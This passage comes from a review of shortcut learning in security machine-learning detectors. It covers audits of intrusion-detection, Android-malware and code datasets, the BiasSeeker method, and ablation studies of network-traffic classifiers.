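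Component count, payload size, depth and density ranked highest in importance, sensitive words in the middle, and timing last. If these are impurity importances, as is usual for random forests, the ranking is biased towards counts and sizes. Uddin and Hajira also retrained the forest on one group of fields at a time, an ablation that avoids this bias. The last column follows from the F1 score, because recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), its value when precision is perfect.

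| Fields used | Number of fields | F1 | Lowest possible recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural only | 8 | 0.772 | 63% |
| Semantic only | 5 | 0.691 | 53% |
| Bindings only | 3 | 0.642 | 47% |
| All | 18 | 0.843 | 73% |

Some of this reliance on structure is legitimate. In layout abuse, the excess structure is the attack, and the forest caught every case in the test set. Phishing payloads have extra fields because the victim needs somewhere to type a password, and a sensible reviewer would also notice extra fields in a booking form.

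But these two attacks account for only 307 of the 1,000 malicious payloads, and the structural fields alone were enough to catch at least 63% of attacks in the test. Roughly half of the attacks caught must therefore have added no components. The forest may have detected these by payload size, since swapping a label or inserting the words "approved without review" changes the number of bytes. If so, it has partly learned to recognise the generator's edits, and an attacker who used other wording could escape it.

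The semantic fields may have a similar weakness, because their list of sensitive words includes "password", "credit card", "ssn" and "secret", which the generator also inserts into its attacks. But the fields may also understate how useful meaning could be, because the mismatch score divides by the number of components. One deceptive button among 20 components scores only 0.05. The forest did worst on manipulative interfaces, the attack that depends most on what the labels mean. A detector that examined each button separately might do much better, as Uddin and Hajira suggest.

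Adding the other ten fields to the structural ones raised F1 from 0.772 to 0.843, but the ablation also includes no score for the semantic and binding fields together without the structural ones, so it is unclear how much structure adds to them. All the scores come from a single split with 200 attacks in the test set, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

A better test of legitimacy would apply the generator's edits to harmless payloads, such as swapping one harmless label for another of a different length or adding an ordinary address field to a form. If the forest flagged these payloads, that would suggest it had learned to detect the edits rather than the attacks.

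## Audits of datasets and of published studies

Most of these suspicious rules could be explained by how the recordings were made, so several teams have audited datasets directly. They read the raw traffic, the source code and the programs that turn recordings into tables, and found that a few routine decisions can tie an auxiliary field to the label. These include running every attack from one machine, collecting the classes from different places or at different times, and labeling records by address and time without checking their content.

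### One attacking machine and one target page

In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a thesis on network intrusion detection systems, Flood (2025) audited seven datasets that together contain more than 65 kinds of attack. Flood grouped each attack's flows by port and approximate byte count, then looked up examples from each group in the raw recordings.

In the UNSW-NB15 dataset, attacks and harmless traffic have different TTL values, apparently because the machines ran different operating systems. The TTL and the protocol alone separate the two classes with 98% accuracy. Flood edited the attack records to have the TTL values of harmless traffic and to look like UDP, and every model tested then misclassified every attack. Because the edited records were not working attacks, the results show what the models relied on but not how easily a real attacker could evade them.

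In CIC-IDS-2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the Apache web server's default page. In 97% of these flows, the server's packets totalled 11,595 bytes, give or take 1%, a total that never occurs in the harmless traffic. This makes the dataset useless for comparing detectors of such attacks. LUCID, a neural network that takes ten measurements from each of a flow's first ten packets, was 99.7% accurate in Flood's test. A random forest that used only two size totals and the flow's duration was equally accurate. Most of both models' errors were on failed connections, and once Flood removed those, the forest made no errors.

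Flood also trained random forests on one field at a time and recorded the best F1 score for each attack. In 38 of the 65 attack classes with a published score, a single field reached at least 0.95. Only one of 12 anomaly-detection datasets from outside network security, most of them real data, had such a field.

A single field can score highly without being a shortcut, but Flood saw few connections between the highest-scoring fields and how the attacks work. For example, the client's initial TCP window identified a flooding tool called Hulk almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but a forest using the same field identified no Hulk flows in CIC-IDS-2017. If the window reflected the attack, it should have been useful in both datasets, so the result supports the view that the window identifies the machine, at least for this tool.

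### Classes from different sources

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this difference will probably end up with harmless apps from one store and malicious apps from another.

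To measure the effect, the team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one, and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. They trained linear classifiers on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play | Relative change |
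| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN | Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | −12.2% |
| DREBIN | Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | −3.9% |
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | −1.4% |
| OPSEQS | Recall | 0.883 | 0.734 | −16.9% |
| OPSEQS | Precision | 0.822 | 0.713 | −13.3% |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 | −2.5% |

With DREBIN's features, the share of malware the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy hardly changed because ten out of eleven apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store.

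The experiment changed both the source of the malicious apps and the apps themselves, so it does not isolate the effect of the shortcut. Malware that gets into Google Play may be better disguised, which could explain some of the drop in recall.

### Labels assigned by address and time

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traces how CIC-IDS-2017 was made, from raw packets to finished table. It found that the dataset's creators had labelled a flow as an attack whenever it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during the period of that attack. The published files include the addresses and the timestamp, so a model that receives those columns can reproduce the labels without learning anything about attacks. Engelen and colleagues recommend removing these columns before training, but consider it debatable whether to remove the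 destination port as well.

This labelling rule also produced wrong labels. In most of the flows it labelled as password guessing on a website, the attacker sent no data. Two out of three attempts by bot-infected machines to connect to their controller failed, but the rule labelled these as bot traffic too.

A second error came from CICFlowMeter, the program that grouped the packets into flows. In TCP, each side sends a FIN packet when it has finished sending data, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset and up to half of some attack classes.

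The team repaired the program and rebuilt the flows. They then relabelled attack flows, other than port scans, as "attempted" if the attacker had sent no data, and counted these as harmless. The table gives the number of flows at each stage and the recall of a random forest trained on the original and final versions.

| Class | Original flows | After rebuilding | After relabelling | Recall, original | Recall, final |
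| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hulk flood | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 for every version, so it did not reflect the errors or the improvement. The final figure for cross-site scripting is based on about seven test flows. The published count of attempted flows, 447,362, appears to be a mistake, because it equals the number of harmless flows that disappeared in the rebuilding, and relabelling removed only 9,103 flows in total from the attack classes.

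On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise the fragments. It used four fields to tell the fragments of different attacks apart, including the number of packets from the client and the client's initial window. The values of all four fields came from quirks of the attack tools. Mutalib and colleagues interpreted the initial window as a sign of malicious behaviour, but they may have seen the same effect if their copy of the dataset contained these fragments.

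The forest had learned to identify bot traffic by the presence of a reset packet (RST), which a machine can send to refuse a connection. After the correction, the absence of a reset was an important sign of a bot, because the relabelling had moved failed connections into the harmless class. The relabelling is defensible, since a refused connection carries no commands, but the reset field still reflects a labelling decision. The test set also changed along with the training set, so the rise in recall from 45% to 99% partly reflects an easier task.

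Slowhttptest ties up a server by sending a request in pieces with pauses in between. The class lost two thirds of its flows, but its scores barely changed. After the correction, the forest switched to using the gaps between packets. Timing is legitimate evidence for this attack because a human analyst would also check those gaps.

Hulk is supposed to make the server hold connections open, but the version used for the recordings asked the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective. The forest therefore achieved its 99% recall on an attack that did not work as intended.

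Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) also reviewed CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. Their repository, *CNS2022 Code*, has scripts for relabelling both datasets and instructions to delete one recording from the 2018 dataset because it contains the previous day's traffic and produces duplicate flows. A separate audit, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, also found flaws in the 2017 dataset's labels.

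### Classes recorded at different times

Kitsune's developers tested their detector on a 119-minute recording of the Mirai malware on a network of three PCs and nine smart devices. Arp and colleagues found that the attack begins after 74 minutes and that all harmless activity seems to stop at the same moment. They suspected that someone had merged separate recordings. A detector can separate the classes in such data using almost anything that differs between the two periods.

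They compared Kitsune, which computes 115 features for each packet, with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window. If Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of this count in clean traffic, the rule flags packets when the count is outside the range

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule's recall was 99.6% and Kitsune's was 88.2%. Arp and colleagues argue that this recording cannot justify a complex detector. They do not claim that the rule would catch Mirai in practice, where the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

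Each attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 took place within a short period. CADE, a system for recognising unfamiliar kinds of attack, used the timestamp as an input. Its developers trained it on harmless traffic and two attacks, then tested whether it recognised a third attack as new. Flood repeated the test with and without the timestamp, on both the original dataset and the version corrected by Liu and colleagues, and measured performance by F1 score.

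| New attack | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 0 |
| Hulk flood | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

Flood overstates the result in concluding that performance was severely degraded in every setup except the original one. On the corrected data, CADE detected Hulk and infiltration almost perfectly without the timestamp. Only its detection of password guessing collapsed in both versions.

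Labeling errors probably explain the infiltration result. In the original dataset, parts of that attack were labeled "harmless", and the infiltration class contained copies of harmless flows. Because the content of the two classes was mixed, the timestamp may have been the best signal left.

### Artefacts in source code

Arp and colleagues also audited a dataset of 39,757 snippets of source code, 26% of which had a vulnerability involving a buffer, a block of memory reserved for data. They read some of the snippets by hand and noticed that certain buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then ran a search and found that 115 of 116 buffers with 32 characters were in safe snippets, as were 96 of 100 buffers with 1,024 characters.

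VulDeePecker, a neural network trained on this dataset, probably could not use these sizes directly, because its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders such as INT1. Arp and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to tell how big a buffer is. The skewed sizes are also too rare to explain much of the network's accuracy. Buffers of 100 characters are more common, occurring more than 6,000 times, but 68% of them are in safe snippets, close to the 74% of all snippets that are safe.

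The evidence that the network used other artefacts is better. The team scored how much each token (a word or symbol in the code) influenced each decision. INT1 was among the ten most influential tokens in 71% of snippets and the opening bracket in 61%, though brackets are common in both classes. VulDeePecker also takes only 50 tokens of each snippet as input, which sometimes leaves out the information needed to tell whether the code is vulnerable. A model that still classifies such snippets correctly must be using something other than the flaw.

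The team then trained a linear model on runs of three tokens, ignoring where in the snippet they appeared.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | Recall at 2.9% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |
| Automatically chosen standard models | 850,000 | 0.982 | 89.4% |

The linear model's success suggests that VulDeePecker gained nothing from following the order of the code. The useful tokens were not necessarily artefacts, because a call to a dangerous function could also appear as a run of three tokens.

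The cause was easier to establish in a related task, identifying who wrote a program. The dataset came from a competition in which 204 programmers had each solved the same eight problems. To save time, many had pasted a personal template, including code they never used, into every file. When the team deleted the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two published methods fell by 48%. After retraining without that code, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. Both methods had relied heavily on the unused code but could do nearly as well without it. Similarly, shuffling a field can reduce accuracy far more than dropping it and retraining.

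### How common the problem is

Arp and colleagues chose these cases after reviewing 30 papers from the previous ten years of four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper for ten common faults, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found spurious correlations in six papers (20%). In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, which is a frequent cause of spurious correlations. Every paper had at least three faults.

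The 20% is probably an underestimate, because the reviewers counted a fault only if it was clear from the paper or its code and data. When a paper included no attempt to explain its model's decisions, the reviewers often could not tell whether the fault was present. However, the team picked papers in which machine learning was prominent, covering a variety of security topics, rather than sampling at random. Of the 135 authors the team contacted, 49 replied, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings.

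Flood's thesis contains the closest later count, a review of 38 papers that used the seven audited intrusion datasets. Of these, 28 assumed that no field revealed the label for reasons unrelated to the attack, and two more partly assumed this. 33 of the papers accepted the datasets' labels entirely. These figures measure how often researchers failed to check their data, so they are not comparable with the 20%. Flood also re-examined four of the studies in detail, including LUCID and CADE, and found that the design of the data had affected the results of all four, but considers the sample too small to generalise from.

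Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022), in *Pillars of Sand*, counted attack classes instead of papers. They examined 67 classes in five datasets for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Classes with more than half of flows affected | Classes partly affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive attack traffic | 22 | 5 |
| Side effects of the simulation that invite shortcuts | 16 | 1 |
| Unclear what the attack is | 10 | 1 |
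| Wrong labels | 6 | 14 |
| Attack had no effect | 5 | 1 |

Only 10 classes had none of these problems. For almost every class, a network that compared pairs of flows reached 95% accuracy after training on 200 samples. Repetition makes this worse, because a random split puts nearly identical flows in both the training and test sets.

### BiasSeeker

Manual audits are slow, and a raw recording can have hundreds of fields. Wang and colleagues built BiasSeeker to narrow down the fields an expert has to examine. It works on the data alone, without a trained detector.

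BiasSeeker extracts every field from every packet, converts the values to numbers and discards fields that hardly vary. It then scores how much each field X reveals about the label Y. The basis is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of a field value x and a label y. Mutual information is zero if the field and the label are independent, but a field with many values gets a positive score by chance. BiasSeeker therefore uses adjusted mutual information (AMI):

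AMI = ( I(X; Y) − E[I] ) / ( max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I] )

E[I] is the average mutual information after random shuffling, and H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. An AMI of 0 means that the field and the label agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they determine each other. In the running example, the error code has an AMI of 0.65 and the suspicious text has 0.51. A high score therefore only makes a field a candidate shortcut.

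An expert then sorts the candidates into three types, each with its own check:

| Type | Examples | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-leakage identifiers | Addresses, ports, the server name sent when an encrypted connection starts | Blank or randomise the field, retrain, and measure the accuracy |
| Relative artefacts | Packet sequence numbers, TCP timestamps | Replace each value by a relative one, such as the change since the previous packet, and see how far the AMI falls |
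| Task-agnostic fields | TTL, window size, checksums | Compare the field's distribution within each class between two datasets |

The check for relative artefacts works because a timestamp's leading digits stay the same throughout a connection and can identify it, while the differences between timestamps carry real timing information. For task-agnostic fields, BiasSeeker uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from a fast, stable network with traffic from a slow one that lost packets. The divergence was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length, so a detector that relies on window size is more likely to fail when network conditions change.

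The study applied the method to 19 public datasets for classifying VPN traffic, malware and encrypted apps. Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks. Switching from absolute to relative timestamps reduced the AMI most in the malware datasets.

They then retrained a neural network and a decision tree on six of the datasets with various fields blanked out. Without addresses and ports, both models lost accuracy on all six, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. The paper reports the same for the server name, but in its results accuracy rose in 4 of the 12 comparisons when the name was blank. Lower accuracy on held-out data shows only that a field was useful on that data.

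### Shortcuts that the ranking can miss

Wang and colleagues' argument that shortcuts should appear near the top of the ranking does not hold in general. It assumes that a model can exploit a field only if the field has some mutual information with the label, which is not always true, and even a field that has some may not rank near the top.

Suppose a team tries to avoid tying attacks to one machine. On Monday, machine A attacks and machine B browses, and on Tuesday they swap roles. Each machine sends 1,000 flows a day.

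| | Monday | Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine A | 1,000 attacks | 1,000 harmless flows |
| Machine B | 1,000 harmless flows | 1,000 attacks |

Half of each machine's flows are attacks, and so are half of each day's. Machine and day therefore each have zero mutual information with the label, and BiasSeeker would rank them last. But together they determine the label completely, and a neural network could learn the combination. Having each machine both attack and browse on each day would remove this shortcut.

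A field can also rank low even though it predicts the label perfectly on its own. Suppose the 1,000 attacks in the running example came from 100 addresses and the 9,000 harmless requests from 900 others, with ten requests from each. The address then identifies every attack, but its AMI is only about 0.04, far below the error code's 0.65. This happens because the formula divides by the larger of the two entropies, and 1,000 equally common addresses have an entropy of 10 bits, while the label has less than half a bit. The problem matters less in the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, because many of them have dozens of classes and so a much higher label entropy. For a detector with two classes, mutual information divided by the label's entropy would be a better guide. It would give the address about 1 and the error code 0.68, but it needs a correction for chance when a field has many values.

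Scoring pairs of fields would reveal the swapped machines. A table with 80 fields has 3,160 pairs, which a computer can easily check, but 82,160 combinations of three. Combined fields also have more distinct values, so more of them will seem to predict the label by chance.

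## Experiments that remove the auxiliary fields or the content

An audit can show that a field predicts the label, but not how much a detector gains from that field. Researchers measure this gain by ablation, which means removing part of the input and comparing performance before and after. They can remove the auxiliary fields to see whether performance falls, or the content to see whether the detector still performs well without it. In either case, they can test a finished detector on the altered input or train a new one on what is left, and the two procedures measure different things.

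### What each design can prove

In the running example, the company's tree has a threshold of one half. The company blanks the status column by recording every request as "no error", and the text column by recording every text as "not suspicious".

| Change | Accuracy | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.2% | 90% |
| Status blanked in the finished tree | 90.0% | 0% |
| Status removed, tree retrained | 96.1% | 70% |
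| Text blanked in the finished tree | 97.2% | 90% |
| Text removed, tree retrained | 97.2% | 90% |

The finished tree flags nothing when the status column is blank. If the company filled the column with error codes instead, the tree would flag everything and its accuracy would be 10%. Shuffling the column gives an accuracy of 81.4%. All three results show that the tree depends on the status code, but the size of the drop in accuracy depends on the replacement values.

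Retraining avoids this problem because the new tree never had a status column, but it doesn't test the original tree. Suppose a second company has the same log but a detector that looks only at the text. If it removed the text and retrained, it would also get 97.2%, because the algorithm would learn the error rule. To tell the two companies' detectors apart, you would have to blank the text in the finished detectors. Recall would fall to zero for the second company's detector and stay at 90% for the first's.

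| Experiment | If performance falls | If performance holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank the auxiliary fields in a finished detector | The detector depended on them, or the blank values confused it | The detector did not need them, though it may use a duplicate |
| Remove the auxiliary fields and retrain | They held information that the other fields lack, legitimate or not | The other fields are enough for this test, but may include further shortcuts |
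| Blank the content in a finished detector | The detector depended on it, or the blank content confused it | The detector did not need the content |
| Remove the content and retrain | The algorithm found no good rule without it | A rule that ignores the content does well on this test |

Jacobs and colleagues scrambled bytes of VPN traffic in the input to an already trained network. Uddin and Hajira removed the content and retrained a forest on only the structural fields of AegisUI.

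### An Internet-of-Things dataset with and without timestamps

In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) retrained four kinds of model on different sets of fields. Their dataset, CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, has 3,617,388 flows from a test network of connected devices. Its creators recorded harmless traffic first, then one attack after another on later days, in 126 capture sessions. Most of these sessions also contain harmless traffic.

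| Recording, in order of time | Flows | Share that are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless traffic only | 849,395 | 0% |
| Denial of service | 960,657 | 61.8% |
| ARP spoofing (redirecting other machines' traffic through the attacker's) | 70,915 | 86.1% |
| MQTT injection (false messages in a protocol for devices) | 396,914 | 0.1% |
| Port scanning | 130,229 | 39.3% |
| Password guessing | 31,824 | 0.7% |
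| SQL injection | 105,107 | 32.2% |
| DNS beaconing (contacting a controller through name lookups) | 1,072,347 | 0.2% |

Excluding ARP spoofing, one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows. The date and the sender's address are therefore obvious candidates for shortcuts.

Roy and Minu put 80% of each attack's capture sessions in the training set and the rest in the test set, so no session was in both. They repeated this with three random seeds. The harmless recording has no session labels, so they could not split it by session.

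All four feature sets include 55 behavioural fields, such as traffic volumes, packet sizes, gaps between packets and TCP flags. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless traffic, with its standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Fields | LightGBM (boosted trees) | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour, 12 protocol and application fields, 2 ports, 6 host identifiers | 88.4 ± 6.4 | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 89.9 ± 6.4 |
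| The same without host identifiers | 88.1 ± 6.5 | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 89.3 ± 6.5 |
| Behaviour only | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |
| Behaviour and 6 timestamps | 99.3 ± 0.4 | 97.4 ± 1.2 | 84.1 ± 13.0 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |

Timestamps helped the two tree models because a tree can isolate a period with two thresholds and then apply behavioural tests within it. During the ARP spoofing sessions, for example, 86% of flows were attacks, so a model could catch every attack by flagging everything from that period. LightGBM's recall on that attack rose from 36% to 99.5% with timestamps. Separating the capture sessions did not prevent this, because different sessions of one attack come from the same period.

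A linear model multiplies the time by a fixed weight, so later flows can only become steadily more suspicious or steadily less. Neither pattern fits the data, where the share of attacks goes from 0% to 62% and 86%, drops to 0.1%, rises to 39% and falls again. The trained linear models gave the timestamps an average weight of 0.26, compared with up to 5.92 for behavioural fields, but their scores stayed the same.

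The neural network did worse with timestamps, mainly because its average recall on denial of service dropped to 72.5%. The standard deviation over three runs was 47.6 points, which implies that recall was close to 100% in two runs and about 18% in the third. Timestamps therefore made training unreliable.

Removing the host identifiers and retraining the models changed the scores by about half a point at most. The original models may still have relied on the attacker's address, because the retrained ones could have kept their scores by switching to ports or to fields such as a client's software fingerprint. Blanking the addresses in the original models' inputs, without retraining, would have tested this.

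All four averages rose when Roy and Minu also removed the ports and the protocol and application fields. They conclude that these fields had made the models overfit to the test network. However, the gains were between 1.3 and 4.5 points, while the scores varied by 6 to 8 points between seeds. The gains may have been more consistent than those figures suggest, because the models shared the same three splits, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations. The conclusion is plausible, but three runs with this much variation don't firmly establish it.

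The variation probably comes from which sessions ended up in the test set. The three nonlinear models had the same standard deviation to two decimal places when using behaviour alone, and their recall on the largest attacks hardly changed from seed to seed. The next table gives the behaviour-only recall for each attack.

| Attack | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
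| Denial of service | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.0% |
| Port scanning | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 91.9% |
| SQL injection | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Password guessing | 92.8% | 98.4% | 66.0% | 28.8% |
| MQTT injection | 88.6% | 88.8% | 86.5% | 45.9% |
| ARP spoofing | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| DNS beaconing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Roy and Minu take the top three rows as evidence that these attacks have genuine behavioural signatures. That is reasonable for floods and scans, which consist of unusual numbers of packets or connections. It is doubtful for SQL injection, where the malicious part is text that none of the 55 fields contains. The models more likely recognised the traffic pattern of the attack tool, which was the same in training and testing. If so, the fields left after removing the obvious identifiers still gave the models a shortcut.

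DNS beaconing was the only attack the models stopped detecting altogether. With all 75 fields, the three nonlinear models each had a recall of 27.78%, with a standard deviation of 4.81. Those figures would fit runs of 25%, 25% and 33%, so they may depend on a handful of flows. With behaviour only, recall was zero in every run.

It is unclear whether this was a loss of legitimate evidence. Roy and Minu attribute the original 27.78% recall to the attacker's IP address. If they are right, the models detected the beacons only through a shortcut. But switching to behavioural features alone also removed ports, protocol fields and application fields, and the paper gives no DNS figure for removing only the host identifiers. Some of the recall may therefore have come from fields that would also help on another network.

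Each beacon looks like an ordinary name lookup, with packets of 60 to 80 bytes and a normal duration. The recurrence of these lookups could reveal the beacons, but a detector that judges every flow separately cannot detect it. Roy and Minu suggest combining flows over time but have not tried this.

They also retrained LightGBM with a conventional random split, in which flows from one session can appear in both the training and test sets. Without host identifiers, its recall on attacks was 94%, compared with 80% when sessions were kept apart. But macro-F1 was 88% with both splits, because the model also raised more false alarms with the random split. The two test sets contained different mixtures of traffic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leakage.

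### Packets from the same connection

Leakage between training and test sets had a much larger effect on models that classify single packets. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) tested the network foundation models that other teams had reported to be up to 98% accurate on encrypted traffic. It also introduced Pcap-Encoder, one of the models that Beltiukov and colleagues later tested on repaired datasets.

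Such models are usually tested by splitting the data packet by packet into training and test sets. Even when port numbers are hidden, a model can then match a test packet to training packets from the same connection by its timestamp, sequence number and acknowledgment number. The last two count the bytes sent in each direction from a random starting value.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with the model ET-BERT, whose task was to match each packet to one of 120 websites. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

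| Data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| The same finished model, with the three fields randomised in the test packets | 19.5% |
| The three fields randomised everywhere, model retrained | 52.2% |
| Every flow kept whole in either the training or the test set | 28.0% |

The drop to 19.5% shows that the finished model depended on these fields. Retraining recovered 33 points, so the model could partly replace them. Some of the replacements were probably also leakage, because accuracy was still 24 points above the score with whole flows. Other fields can also identify a connection. For example, many systems increase the identification number by one with each packet.

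The six models lost very different amounts of accuracy. In this comparison, Zhao and colleagues retrained all of each model's weights for the task. "Apps" means identifying 16 applications in a collection that includes VPN traffic.

| Model | Websites, packets split | Websites, flows kept whole | Apps, packets split | Apps, flows kept whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 96.8% | 82.8% |
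| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 98.4% | 80.4% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 89.6% | 70.4% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 94.3% | 85.6% |

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. For the tests with whole flows, Zhao and colleagues also cut every class in the training set to the size of the smallest, so the models had less data to learn from. A single packet also contains little information. When the models classified whole flows instead of single packets, netFound identified the right website 90.8% of the time, with no flow in both the training and test sets.

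Keeping flows whole when splitting the data is not always enough. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, trained a model on packet sizes, directions and timings, with addresses and other identifiers removed. On recordings from a 5G network, its macro-F1 was 0.992 when flows were split at random and 0.567 when each recording was kept entirely in one set. Each recording contained a single application, so recognising the recording was almost as good as recognising the application. The model could apparently recognise recordings without any identifiers.

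The 0.567 exaggerates the effect, because some applications had only one or two recordings. In one split, Zepeto was the only virtual-world application in the training set and Roblox was the only one in the test set, so the model had to recognise an application it had never seen.

In a month of traffic from a national research network, Sharma and colleagues found that separating training and test data by day, time or client made no difference, but separating them by server reduced macro-F1 from 0.780 to 0.588. They train a small decision tree on one identifier at a time to find out in advance which split a dataset needs. On the 5G data, a tree given only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 with a random split and exactly 0 when no recording appeared in both training and test data. This is an extreme form of content removal, since the tree receives nothing about the traffic itself.

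### Encrypted payloads without headers, and headers without payloads

In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 ablations on two of these models, ET-BERT and YaTC, to test the common claim that neural networks can find patterns in encrypted data other than its length.

They first checked whether the datasets behind this claim were encrypted. In ISCXVPN2016, the VPN collection used in many of these studies, they counted 98.9% of sessions as unencrypted. The figures were 94.7% for a malware collection and 89.3% for a collection of traffic from the anonymity network Tor. By contrast, more than 93% of the pages that Chrome loaded in October 2024 were encrypted. The counts may be too high because they rest on detecting protocols such as TLS and QUIC, so traffic encrypted in some other way could have been counted as unencrypted. They also include sessions unrelated to the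 applications, which other teams filter out. Still, models trained on the raw collections had access to a great deal of plain text.

The ablations used ten classes from each of two newer datasets of encrypted traffic, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained the models after each change. The table gives average accuracies for the six input formats in which samples from one connection can be in both the training and test sets.

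| Input | ET-BERT | YaTC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Addresses and ports randomised | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Also sequence numbers and other values specific to a connection | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Addresses, ports, timestamps and window size randomised | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| All of these fields and any visible server name randomised | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Headers only, with addresses and ports randomised | 0.63 | 0.57 |
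| Encrypted payload only | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Payload only, every byte replaced by the same value | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Payload only, every byte replaced by a random value | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The models did no better with real encrypted data than with random bytes, so they had found no patterns in it. YaTC still beat chance because overwriting the payload preserves its length. Giving every byte the same value made the length easier to detect, and its accuracy rose. ET-BERT's input format does not preserve lengths in a usable form, so its accuracy stayed near chance.

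Once the addresses and ports were random, randomising either the connection values or the timing fields lowered each model's score by 4 to 6 points. Randomising both groups together lowered ET-BERT's score by 14 points and YaTC's by 11, more than the separate losses combined. This would happen if the fields carried some of the same information, like the status code and the error-page flag in the two-tree forest.

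A payload can also include readable data. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) scrambled parts of the payloads in the collection of 120 websites. Their own model identified 90.4% of flows correctly from the first five packets. Scrambling the first packet's payload reduced this to 61.1%, while scrambling the other four reduced it only to 89.0%. The first packet often contains the server's opening message, which includes unencrypted connection settings that may reflect only how someone configured the server.

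Classifiers can depend on IP addresses even when no flow has packets in both the training and test sets. Using this kind of split, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the input to Pcap-Encoder and retrained its final layers. On the website task, its macro-F1 was 63.7% with the full input, 63.6% without the payload and 13.0% without IP addresses. LightGBM, trained on header fields that experts chose, fell from 82.4% to 40.6% without addresses. Liu, Mao and colleagues found a similar dependence when they classified whole flows. ET-BERT's macro-F1 rose from 60.0% to 85.2% when they left addresses and ports in the input.

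Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise against ever using addresses or ports, while Zhao and colleagues consider their use a design choice, since a model for a particular network might reasonably rely on them. The second view fits the definition of a shortcut better, because an address remains good evidence as long as the same website uses it. The case for removal is stronger in attack detection, since attackers can change their addresses at will.

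### Vulnerable code from word counts

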